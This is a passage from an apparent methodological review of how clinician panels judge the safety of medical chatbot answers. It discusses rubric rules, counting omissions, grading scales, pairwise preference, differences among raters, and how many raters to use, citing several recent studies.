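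The rule also magnifies small slips. The clinicians' high-harm grades for "guides to human care" came from seven different items. Imagine a conversation that meets all seven, and clinicians who each wrongly fail an item 2% of the time. Each clinician would then give the high-harm grade with probability

$$1 - 0.98^7 \approx 13\%$$

and three clinicians would fail to be unanimous about 34% of the time. The disagreement that Bentley and colleagues report for this dimension was also 34%. The match is a coincidence, since many of the real conversations did not meet all seven items, but it shows that careful raters can produce a lot of disagreement under this rule.

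Averaging the items would reduce the extreme splits, but it would also let good advice offset a dangerous sentence. A chatbot that describes a suicide method should get the bottom grade even if it also recommends a therapist. A worst-item rule suits faults like that, which are dangerous on their own, but is much less suited to incomplete advice about barriers to care.

### How much one dimension weighs

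The 270 labels on each dimension were far from equally severe.

| Dimension | High-harm labels | Share of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 4 | 1.5% |
| Confirms risk | 145 | 53.7% |
| Guides to human care | 134 | 49.6% |
| Supportive conversation | 2 | 0.7% |
| Follows AI boundaries | 37 | 13.7% |
| All five | 322 of 1,350 | 23.9% |

The "confirms risk" dimension accounted for 45% of the high-harm labels. Without it, the high-harm rate would fall from 23.9% to 16.4% (177 of 1,080) for the same chatbot answers. A panel could defend either rubric. Clinicians are taught to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, but some might judge a chatbot that gives a crisis line without asking as imperfect rather than highly harmful.

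The unsafe rate would rise if the researchers counted conversations instead of dimensions. If one high-harm dimension were enough to make a conversation unsafe, the same forms for the same chatbots would give a rate of at least 54% of conversations, rather than 24% of labels. In the clinicians' labels, "confirms risk" alone reaches 54%.

### Whole answers or single sentences

Splitting a rubric into dimensions still leaves the clinician with a long text to judge. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025; framework called LongQAEval in an earlier version) tested whether splitting the text helps too. It used 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, each with answers from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians hired through a freelancing site worked in two groups of three, so three physicians judged each answer. They rated whole answers in some batches and one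 highlighted sentence at a time in others, with up to six sentences per answer.

The physicians judged correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks, such as reasons not to take a drug. The earlier version called this last dimension "safety". Bologna and colleagues chose risk disclosure instead of possible harm because false statements can also harm readers, and they wanted a dimension distinct from correctness.

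They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. With two labels, it is the same as PABAK.

| Dimension | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The sentence-by-sentence column has two values because the researchers scored those ratings both individually and combined into a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. For risk communication, the gain over whole-answer rating nearly disappears with one of these scoring methods, so the researchers did not conclude that rating by sentence helped.

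Part of the improvement on correctness may come from how agreement was measured. When raters judged each sentence separately, the three sources scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for correctness, so nearly every label was the same. Randolph's kappa, like PABAK, doesn't adjust for that. The result for relevance is harder to attribute to the measure. A sentence that seems irrelevant on its own may be needed in the answer as a whole.

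The rating format also changed how the sources compared at communicating risks. When the physicians rated whole answers, Llama scored 0.38, GPT-4 0.20 and the human physicians 0.03. When they rated sentence by sentence, the scores were 0.31, 0.31 and 0.29. Judged by the whole-answer scores, physicians hardly ever mention risks, but by the sentence scores all three sources are about equally poor at it. One reason may be that an answer passed in the combined sentence ratings if a single sentence mentioned any risk. An answer could pass by mentioning an upset stomach even if it left out serious bleeding.

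Rating an answer sentence by sentence took almost twice as long as rating it whole, at 460 seconds against 239. Bologna and colleagues found that rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer and gave results that correlated above 0.8 with those from six. Sampling three sentences is sensible for measuring average correctness but risky for finding rare dangers, because a random sample of three from an answer of eight sentences will miss a single dangerous one five times in eight.

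### Whether omissions count

Even when an answer is split into sentences, raters cannot highlight an omission, such as the missing warning in the warfarin reply. Bologna and colleagues suggest that agreement on risks stayed low because raters had to work out what the answer should have said.

Leaving omissions out of the definition would make labeling easier but would exclude most of what clinicians consider dangerous. In Bentley and colleagues' data, 282 of the 322 high-harm labels (88%) were for something the chatbot failed to do, such as asking about suicidal thoughts or giving a crisis line. The other 40 were for something it did, mainly diagnosing the user or sharing information about suicide methods. If omissions had not counted, the high-harm rate would have been about 3% instead of 24%. It might have been slightly higher, because the form could skip the remaining items once one had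 settled the grade.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found much the same with a different method and in other fields of medicine. They built 100 cases from questions physicians had sent to specialists. For each case they listed the actions an adviser might plausibly recommend, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 9 could cause severe harm, as could recommending one rated 1. Scores from 4 to 6 are equivocal. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the models they tested.

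They also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the models. If only harmful recommendations counted as unsafe, this adviser would have an unsafe rate of zero and would score better than any model that made a harmful recommendation. This is a strong argument for counting omissions when evaluating a chatbot that gives advice.

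Listing the actions in advance also makes omissions easier to judge, because physicians have already decided what an answer needs and nobody has to notice a gap while reading. Wu and colleagues report that the three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This is good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on the severity of harm, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm if the action is left out. Wu and colleagues call judgements of severe harm noisy, and they scored an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so, which lowers the severe rate.

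A longer list gives each answer more chances to fail. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which Wu and colleagues concede a generalist might not see as part of the job. The definition in the bacterial vaginosis study offers a reasonable limit, which is to count an omission if the missing advice would probably have changed what the patient did or how soon they got care.

### Grades and where to cut them

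Studies that collected both yes-or-no and graded ratings differ on which format produced better agreement among raters. In *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*, five raters judged 300 answers about an eye disease caused by diabetes. Fleiss' kappa for yes-or-no safety was 0.58, while the ICC(2,1) for the graded scales ranged from 0.81 to 0.87. Yu and colleagues, whose raters used many of the same scales, found better agreement on yes-or-no safety than on graded accuracy. Neither study shows the effect of format alone, because the graded scales measured qualities other than safety. To test that effect, the same clinicians would need to judge the safety of the same answers in both formats.

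More grades will not help if raters use only one of them. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters gave nearly all of 110 answers to vascular and surgical patients the same clinical-risk grade. They disagreed on only two answers, yet kappa was 0.49 even with partial credit for near misses.

A graded scale lets researchers publish the unsafe rate at every cut-off. In the VERA-MH ratings, 23.9% of labels were "high potential for harm" and another 33.6% were "suboptimal". The unsafe rate would be 57.5% if every grade below best practice counted as unsafe.

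*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) merges two grades of safety concern in its abstract. From July to September 2024, clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya could press a button in the medical record to get advice on their patient from GPT-4o. A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and recorded a major safety concern about the model's advice in 37 (2.5%) and a minor one in 78 (5.3%). The abstract combines the two and reports "actively harmful recommendations" in 115 consultations (7.8%).

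The merged rate is three times the rate of major concerns, and its label fits the minor concerns poorly and does not fit all the major ones. Agweyu and colleagues audited the major concerns and found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes, rather than harmful advice that the model had introduced. The clinics' follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

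One reviewer reported ten of the 37 major concerns. Most records had a single reviewer, and each reviewer read 60 to 120 records, so this reviewer found major concerns in roughly 8% to 17% of them, compared with about 2% for the rest of the panel. All the reviewers had passed a calibration exercise on 30 practice records, but it allowed ratings one step away from the reference answer. A one-step difference between "minor" and "major" matters a lot when so few answers are major.

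The study also shows that reviewers can judge advice unsafe even when it does well on other measures of quality. They found that the model's advice fully or mostly followed local guidelines in all but 14 consultations. So at least 101 of the 115 consultations with advice judged harmful also met that standard. Some of these may have been sound answers with one bad recommendation, and in others the reviewer may have objected to something that the guidelines do not cover. A rubric that treated following guidelines as proof of safety would have missed nearly all of the 115.

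### Likelihood and severity

A yes-or-no safety label combines judgements of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Two clinicians may agree that the warfarin reply has a small chance of causing a fatal bleed and still label it differently, because one objects to any risk of death and the other considers this risk small enough to accept. Asking about likelihood and severity separately would show that they agree on both and differ only over how much risk to accept.

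In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) asked raters to assume that someone would act on an early medical language model's answer, then estimate how severe the harm could be and how likely it was. This assumption removes one source of disagreement, since raters don't have to guess whether a patient would believe the chatbot. Singhal and colleagues caution that physicians' estimates of severity vary substantially even when they review real harm in hospitals and know far more about the circumstances.

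Agweyu and colleagues asked both questions about the notes that the Kenyan clinicians wrote before consulting the model. These notes are not model answers, but the results show that one set of judgements can produce many different rates.

| What counts as unsafe | Notes | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety concern | 547 | 37.2% |
| Moderate or guaranteed likelihood of harm | 253 | 17.2% |
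| Severe or life-threatening potential harm | 137 | 9.3% |
| Guaranteed harm of any severity | 42 | 2.9% |

The reviewers had a safety concern about 547 notes, but for 51 of these they rated the likelihood of harm as "none". They may have meant that the note was poor practice, or that the error could not have affected that patient. If they had answered a single yes-or-no question about safety, they would probably have labeled those 51 notes unsafe, and the label would not have distinguished them from the 42 in which harm seemed certain.

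Asking raters about the likelihood and severity of harm takes extra time and can produce new disagreements. These questions are most useful for answers that at least one rater has flagged. Researchers could ask for a yes-or-no verdict on every answer and for likelihood and severity only on the flagged ones, which would add little work when flags are rare.

### Choosing between two answers

Some evaluations have clinicians pick the better of two answers, which is quick and needs no scale. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these choices can replace safety ratings. On the online platform MOOVE, more than 700 clinicians from at least 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers from 13 models, without knowing which models had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or below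 means a clinically meaningful failure.

In 5,162 comparisons, the clinician who chose the preferred answer had also scored both answers for harmlessness. The preferred answer scored higher in 54.0% of them, the same in 42.0% and lower in 4.0%. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize the 46.0% in which the preferred answer scored no higher than the other, and conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

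Preference tracks harmlessness more closely than that conclusion implies. When the two harmlessness scores differed, clinicians preferred the safer answer 93% of the time. Most of the 46.0% are ties, and a clinician who finds two answers equally harmless has to choose on other grounds. The 93% may be somewhat inflated, since a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything.

Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The pseudo-R², a measure of how well a model fits yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.59 for the surface features and 0.55 for accuracy and harmlessness. But completeness is more than a surface feature, because most severe errors are omissions. A clinician who preferred the more complete answer may have been choosing the safer one.

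The more serious problem is that a choice between two answers has no fixed standard. If one chatbot recommends ibuprofen to the man on warfarin and another recommends twice the dose, clinicians will prefer the first, although both answers are dangerous. If both chatbots give a clear warning, clinicians still have to reject one. Such choices can't show what share of answers is unsafe, however many are collected.

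Ranking models by preference has the same weakness. The model clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. The second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second from last, failed in 6.8%. Across the 12 models with published scores, there is almost no correlation between preference and failure rate (about −0.06). Elhassan and colleagues print −0.61 on their chart, but the scores in their table do not produce that figure. However, the models did not all face the same cases. Some were given electrocardiograms to read, a task on which about 90% of answers failed, so the lack of correlation may partly reflect which models got the hard cases.

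Pairwise choices are still a good way to find out which of two versions of a chatbot clinicians prefer. A study that uses them can also ask in each comparison whether either answer is unsafe.

### Making a vague criterion checkable

Suppose a rubric contains the criterion "The answer is safe for someone who takes other medicines." The cardiologist and the two family doctors who read the warfarin reply will disagree about whether the reply meets it, because each has to decide how much a referral to a pharmacist makes up for a missing warning. A checkable version would be "The answer states that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding." The reply does not state this, so all three will mark the criterion as failed.

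Tightly specified criteria can produce nearly perfect agreement. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators used such criteria to assess 120 answers about complications after wisdom tooth removal. For every answer, they agreed on whether it handled referral properly and whether it left out something critical to safety. They differed on the overall level of risk for just one answer. According to the study, the narrow criteria and the lack of variation between answers help to explain these results.

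The rewritten criterion misses any mistake that its author did not foresee. Suppose another chatbot warns the man that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, but recommends naproxen instead. Naproxen is in the same class of drugs and carries the same kind of risk. All the raters will agree that the answer meets the criterion, but the man may still end up in hospital. Adding a criterion about naproxen would catch that answer but not other unforeseen mistakes.

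The rewrite also moves the clinical judgement from the raters to whoever writes the rubric. If one author decides alone that a referral to a pharmacist is not enough, the disagreement remains but no longer appears in any agreement figure. Wu and colleagues avoided this by having three physicians independently rate every action on their list, which kept differences over what an answer should contain visible.

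A rubric can keep most of the benefit of checkable criteria and still end with an open question, such as "Does anything else in this answer, or missing from it, put the patient at risk of serious harm? If so, what could happen?" Clinicians will agree less on that question than on the others, but researchers should keep it and report its agreement separately, because it is the only item where clinicians can report a danger the other criteria don't cover, such as naproxen.

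## Choosing who judges

Asking clinicians whether anything in an answer could cause serious harm leaves much to their individual judgment. In the warfarin example, the cardiologist flags the reply and the two family doctors pass it. The split may reflect their specialties, but it could just as well reflect differences between three individuals. The physicians in Forster and colleagues' study differed widely in strictness on the same cases, and neither their country nor their experience predicted who would be strict.

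To show that raters' judgments depend on their group, researchers need several raters from each group to judge the same answers, and the judgments have to differ more between groups than within them. Few studies of model answers meet both conditions.

### Oncologists and radiologists

In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had clinicians from two specialties judge the same texts. An impression is the short summary in a report where the radiologist tells the treating doctor what the scan means. For each of 200 CT scans from a cancer centre, the team compared the original impression with one from GPT-4.1 and one from a custom model trained on the same radiologists' past reports. Some of the researchers work for Rad AI, which makes the custom model.

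Three oncologists, three independent radiologists and the four radiologists who had written the originals rated the impressions without knowing where each came from. They graded the extent of possible harm from 1 (none or low) to 3. The published means and standard deviations imply that they put roughly these shares of impressions above the lowest grade:

| Raters | Original | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
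|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists judging their own cases | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Independent radiologists | 11% | 19% | 12% |
| Oncologists | 15% | 16% | 5% |

A study that used only the oncologists would have found GPT-4.1 much safer than the human radiologists, while one that used only the independent radiologists would have found the two about equally safe. Length may be one reason, since GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words and the originals 41. The oncologists found the longer versions clearer, but both groups of radiologists marked them down heavily for wordiness. Oncologists may consider a missing detail more dangerous than extra text because they have to choose a treatment.

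Clinicians in the same specialty hardly agreed about harm. Phadke and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha within each specialty, using 40 cases that two of its members both rated.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Oncologists | Independent radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Extent of harm | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Preferred version | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Clarity | 0.05 | not rated |
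| Clinical usefulness | −0.09 | not rated |
| Completeness | not rated | 0.30 |
| Correctness | not rated | 0.03 |
| Conciseness | not rated | 0.67 |

The harm scores were close to the bottom of the scale, which lowers alpha. Alpha for conciseness was pushed up because one of the three versions was obviously longer than the others. But the low alphas for harm also mean that the clinicians rarely flagged the same answers. If flags were as common in the shared cases as in the rest, then when one clinician in the group saw harm, a second saw it only about one time in five.

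Each group had only three people and agreement among them was low, so one or two individuals could have produced the apparent difference between oncologists and radiologists. Phadke and colleagues warn that some of their significant results may reflect the preferences of a few raters. They chose not to train the raters because they wanted clinicians' ordinary views, and this may have lowered agreement. They do not report alpha between an oncologist and a radiologist, so the study cannot show whether mixing specialties adds disagreement. In HealthBench's much larger panel, specialty did not explain why physicians disagreed.

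### Specialists, generalists and trainees

Few studies directly compare specialists with generalists as judges. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025) did so using 20 questions that specialists had sent to a hospital consultation service. Each question had an answer from a specialist, one from a generalist, and one from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Specialists preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while generalists liked the two about equally. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time.

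The study gives no good evidence that either group is stricter about harm. Generalists found 12 of the 60 answers potentially harmful and specialists found six, but the two groups' judgments were counted differently. One specialist judged each answer, whereas 11 generalists judged each question's answers. Singhal and colleagues called an answer harmless only if at least 80% of the generalists agreed, so three dissenters were enough to flag it. If about half the generalists objected to each of the 12 flagged answers and none objected to the rest, the average generalist would have flagged about 10% of answers, the same rate as the specialists.

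There is a much larger gap between specialists and trainees in Chiu, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations*. Three specialists, with 19 years' experience on average, and three trainees, with five, rated the same 160 chatbot answers about hospital patients with infections. The specialists called 55% of the answers harmless and the trainees 11%. If "unsafe" meant any degree of harm, the unsafe rate would be 45% with one group and 89% with the other. (The paper gives the harmless shares as 27.71% and 5.63%, because it divides each group's count by the ratings of both groups together.)

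The trainees also saw larger differences between the chatbots. In the published figures, trainees rated GPT-4 about 0.33 points higher than Claude 2 on a combined score from 1 to 5, while specialists rated it only 0.07 points higher.

After looking at individual answers, Chiu and colleagues suggest that specialists, who rated the answers as safer than trainees did, may unintentionally overlook conflicting or inaccurate information. In one case, a patient exposed to tuberculosis had spinal fluid results that suggested an infection of the brain's lining. The chatbot recommended three overlapping antibiotics and failed to consider tuberculosis. Specialists gave its answer an average score of 4.7, close to "harmless", while trainees gave it 2.3. Chiu and colleagues did not investigate why the two groups rated so differently.

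That warning is plausible, but it rests on five examples chosen after the fact, and the paper does not report how much the three specialists disagreed with one another. The specialists also gave higher scores for accuracy, completeness and coherence, which suggests general leniency more than a particular view of harm.

More experienced evaluators are not always more lenient. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert checked the same 70 chatbot answers to real questions about drug treatment. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of the answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Because the study had only one evaluator at each level, these differences may have nothing to do with experience. All three preferred the physician's answer to the chatbot's in at least 97% of cases, even though they disagreed about how many of the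 chatbot's answers contained errors.

### Other experts, patients and the public

People from outside medicine may notice different faults. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians, health equity specialists and members of the public looked for bias in Med-PaLM 2's answers. On 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and equity specialists in 22.0%. When the researchers took the majority view within each group, members of the public reported more bias than either of the other groups. Younger members of the public reported more bias than older ones.

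The gap between the two expert groups depended on the questions. On seven question sets written to draw out bias, physicians reported it at a rate of 14.1% and equity experts at 12.6%. The first pair of figures therefore doesn't show that equity experts are three times as sensitive to bias in general. Adding a second profession also didn't guarantee that someone would catch a given problem. When one answer repeated a false belief that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it.

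These figures are for bias, which need not involve clinical harm. Patients may struggle to spot clinical harm because they would have to know what a good answer contains. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians flagged 16 of 100 ChatGPT answers as possibly harmful, and patients rated the flagged answers just as useful as the rest. But this is weak evidence that patients missed real dangers, because only one of the three physicians had flagged the answer in 15 of the 16 cases.

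Patients can still help by saying what they would do after reading the answer, which clinicians can only guess. The man on warfarin could say whether he would phone the pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. Clinicians could then judge how dangerous his likely action would be.

### Country and type of practice

Clinicians in different countries may have good reasons to label the same answer differently. Advice to have a blood test the next day is sensible where the local clinic has a laboratory but may be useless where the nearest laboratory is a day's journey away.

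The studies described here do not measure how a clinician's country affects unsafe labels. The panel in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* included nine clinicians from the United States, Britain and India, but only one of them judged each answer. If clinicians from two countries labeled answers unsafe at different rates, the difference could come from the answers, the individual clinicians or their countries. Separating these causes would require several clinicians from each country to rate the same answers.

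None of these studies had academic and community doctors judge the same model answers either. Phadke and colleagues, for example, studied a single academic cancer centre and caution that expectations in community practice may differ.

### Three psychiatrists with the same training

The raters in Jafari and colleagues' study were all psychiatrists who had trained in the United States. They spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and scoring practice answers, then scored the 360 answers without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement, measured by ICC(2,1), was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. It was lowest, at 0.09, for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer stated the model's limits and when to seek professional help.

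How far a psychiatrist's score fell from the panel's mean depended somewhat on the topic, but much more on who was rating. The average distance was 0.60 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox, because experts agreed least where the stakes were highest. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

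| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Children and adolescents | Adults | Both |
| Clinical experience | 4 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Outlook | Safety first | Engagement | Cultural context |
| Mean score, all factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

The outlooks come from interviews the researchers held after the scoring. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed harmless answers even if they offered little help. Rater B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a user close the chat and not try again. Rater C thought an answer could suit one cultural community and be wrong for another, and wanted chatbots to be explicit about their limits.

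Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from these coherent but incompatible philosophies, and that better measurement cannot remove it. The interviews make this plausible. But each rater also saw different patients and had practiced for a different number of years, and the reasons people give after scoring may fit the scores better than what actually guided them. Since nobody scored an answer twice, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent.

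### Which way the harm scale runs

Part of the case that raters have coherent philosophies depends on what a high harm score means, and the paper describes the scale in two opposite ways. The appendix rubric defines a severity score of 5 as no foreseeable harm and a 1 as likely death or irreversible harm. In the results, Jafari and colleagues treat higher scores as more harm. They conclude that Rater C found the answers the most harmful and the least helpful, and see this as a sign of a unified outlook.

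The rubric is almost certainly the better guide, because the psychiatrists had it on screen as they scored, and the other reading would mean that all three placed the average answer near the most harmful end of the scale. By the rubric, Rater C gave the safest harm scores and the lowest scores for empathy and boundaries. Rater B, whose main concern was engagement, saw the most harm. A rater who scores quality strictly may therefore be lenient about harm. Picking Rater C as the strictest judge, based on the overall mean, would probably have produced the lowest unsafe rate.

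The rubric's direction also helps explain the low ICCs for harm. Rater C's mean of 4.78 for likelihood is possible only if at least 78% of the scores were 5s. The paper does not give the full distribution of harm scores, but the psychiatrists' severity scores were on average 0.48 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.52 across all eight factors. Their scores were about as far apart on harm as on other factors, yet the ICCs for harm were lower than for every factor except boundaries. The bunching of scores near the safe end of the scale probably explains part of that difference.

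The three raters did disagree about harm, but an ICC of 0.19 overstates how much. If they had differed only in their average severity scores, the typical distance from the panel's mean would still have been 0.27 points.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. The gap between the raters' averages is a simpler explanation for this than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, which is that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), so C's scores hardly varied. The ICC for boundaries is also positive, though tiny.

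### Whether a clearer rule would have helped

Rater C told the interviewers that an answer got a high grade for boundaries only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers did. Rater A accepted an answer if it suggested professional help and did not pretend to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2. If a score below 3 meant "inadequate", Rater C would have reported at least 92% of the answers as inadequate, and Rater A almost none.

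The rubric allowed both readings. It described a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the model's role, with a recommendation of professional care where needed. An answer that has no disclaimer but sends the user to a doctor fits neither description. Rater C seems to have scored such answers on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the referral. One more sentence in the rubric could have specified whether an explicit disclaimer was necessary, and two psychiatrists who followed it would have had much less reason to disagree.

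Jafari and colleagues reply that choosing the rule is itself the value judgement. Both positions are defensible in psychiatric practice, so whoever writes the rule decides which psychiatrist has to set their philosophy aside. They also argue that longer training could produce agreement by making the raters conform, in which case the scores would no longer be independent professional opinions.

A rule does not settle what chatbots ought to do, but a study can measure something consistently without settling that. Raters could record whether each answer contains an explicit reminder and, separately, whether it oversteps. Researchers could then publish one rate that requires the reminder and one that does not. Readers who agree with Rater C could use the first rate, and those who agree with Rater A could use the second. An average of the two raters' scores would not be useful to either group.

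The same approach may reduce some of the disagreement about harm. Rater C said that the harm was often a missed chance to direct someone to help, but the severity scale mentions only "minor omissions" and has no rule for grading an answer that gives a suicidal user no crisis line. Rater B pointed out that the psychiatrists had to imagine the person reading each answer, and might imagine different people. Researchers could add a rule for grading such omissions and describe the user more fully.

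Results from other panels suggest that this kind of detail can help. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study had a rubric that spelled out what counted as high potential for harm, and they agreed much better about replies to suicidal users, although they also shared an employer. Yu and colleagues' raters agreed closely on the safety of answers about diabetic kidney disease. In *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, five raters reached a kappa of 0.842 for the safety of answers to parents about vitamin D deficiency. But clinicians in the kidney disease and vitamin D studies could compare most answers with settled medical advice, which is harder to do with a reply to a suicidal user.

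Jafari and colleagues showed that three psychiatrists disagreed when using one rubric after one training session. Nobody has had the same psychiatrists score the answers again under clearer rules, so we don't know whether the disagreement would persist. If they still disagreed about harm, the case for incompatible philosophies would be much stronger.

### Putting a panel together

The evidence on groups is too thin to support a general rule such as "specialists are stricter". It makes more sense to choose raters by what the model is for. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, for instance, examined how models would perform in Rwanda. The study recruited six local clinicians through a district hospital, seeking senior doctors with at least three years' experience. They judged answers in English and Kinyarwanda, and would know which tests and drugs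 a local patient could get.

Family doctors and pharmacists are a natural choice to judge a chatbot that answers the public's everyday questions, since they deal with the consequences of such advice. But they may miss dangers that only a specialist would recognise. A cardiologist could list those dangers in the rubric, and the family doctors could check every answer for them.

A mixed panel makes sense if several professions will use the model, but researchers should then recruit more than one person from each. With only one pharmacist, for example, they can't tell whether a judgment reflects the profession or the individual. Low agreement on a mixed panel also doesn't prove that the professions disagree. In *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, a multidisciplinary group graded answers about medicines and reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.111. Fleiss'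 kappa counts even a one-step difference on the study's three-point scales as complete disagreement, so the mix of professions may have contributed little to the low score.

Raters' opinions of AI can also affect their labels, even if nobody tells them who wrote an answer. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians correctly identified whether an answer about diabetes came from a model or a clinician in 81% of 864 ratings. Five of the six clinicians could usually tell, and the sixth did no better than chance. This does not seem to have biased their safety labels much, since they flagged model and clinician answers about equally often. A clinician who distrusts medical chatbots might still flag more answers, so researchers should ask raters beforehand what they think of such tools and afterwards who they think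 wrote the answers.

Papers should describe the panel in enough detail for readers to judge how closely its members resemble the people whose opinion matters to them. *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* does part of this with a small table that lists the department, degree, rank, field and years of work of each of its three raters. Researchers should also report the raters' country and type of practice, how they were recruited, and any tie to the model's developer. Jafari and colleagues also recommend asking raters to state their clinical outlook before they begin. A concrete question would probably work better than a general one. For example, researchers could ask whether an answer that leaves out a serious warning is unsafe if it refers the patient to a pharmacist.

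Even a full description of the raters doesn't show how strict each one was, so a paper should report each rater's unsafe rate next to the combined rate. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* reports that the first reviewer considered 16% of the model's answers on radiation oncology harmful, but it gives the second reviewer's results only in a supplement. The second figure belongs beside the first because two clinicians can differ widely. When one pair rated the same answers, one clinician found 30% inappropriate and the other found 48%.

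Suppose the cardiologist in the warfarin example flags 14% of a study's answers and the two family doctors flag 6% and 5%. The average is 8%, which is not close to any of their rates. A reader who sees all three figures will know that the result depends heavily on the cardiologist, and can check whether the cardiologist caught dangers that the family doctors missed.

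## Deciding how many clinicians judge each answer and how to combine their labels

The cardiologist and the two family doctors all read every answer. For the same money, they could have covered three times as many answers by each reading a different third. Published studies use both approaches. Draelos and colleagues relied on one physician's label for each answer, while Yu and colleagues had five clinicians label every answer. A team that collects several labels per answer also has to choose how to combine them.

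To see the effect of these choices, suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answers. Clearly unsafe answers make up 5%, and each clinician flags them with probability 0.9. Borderline answers, like the warfarin reply, make up 15%, and each clinician flags them with probability 0.3. The other 80% are sound, but each clinician flags them by mistake with probability 0.01. On average, a single clinician would flag 9.8% of the chatbot's answers.

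### Three ways to spend 1,200 labels

Suppose six clinicians can each provide 200 labels. The table shows what a team would typically find under three designs. The last column is the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the share of labels that are "unsafe" if all six clinicians are equally strict.

| Design | Answers | Typical result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician per answer | 1,200 | 118 flagged | ±1.7 |
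| One per answer, plus a second on 200 answers | 1,000 | 98 flagged by the first clinician; of the 200, 11 get two flags and 18 get one | ±1.8 |
| Three per answer | 400 | 36 get one flag, 16 get two, 16 get three | ±2.4 |

With one clinician per answer, the team gets the most precise estimate of how often clinicians flag answers, but it learns nothing about agreement. The 118 flags might mark answers that every clinician would flag, or might come from clinicians who each flag a tenth of all answers at random. The team also learns little about how strict any one clinician is. Even if it assigns answers at random, two clinicians' flag rates have to differ by about six percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

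Having a second clinician label a random subset of the answers, without seeing the first label, gives an estimate of agreement and reduces precision only slightly. The estimate is rough, because positive agreement would be about 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 35% to 75%.

The team could get a more precise estimate by giving the second clinicians all 98 flagged answers, mixed with 102 unflagged ones so that nobody can guess the first label. They would again confirm about 55% of the flags, but the interval would narrow to 45–65%. However, a clinician who sees many dangerous answers may start to judge the others differently.

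With three clinicians per answer, the team can see which clinicians flagged each answer, apply any combining rule and say with some confidence which answers are dangerous. But the same number of labels covers only a third as many answers as it would with one clinician each, so the team will see fewer kinds of danger. If a hazard occurs on average once in 500 answers, a set of 400 has a 45% chance of missing it, compared with 9% for a set of 1,200.

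### More answers or more labels

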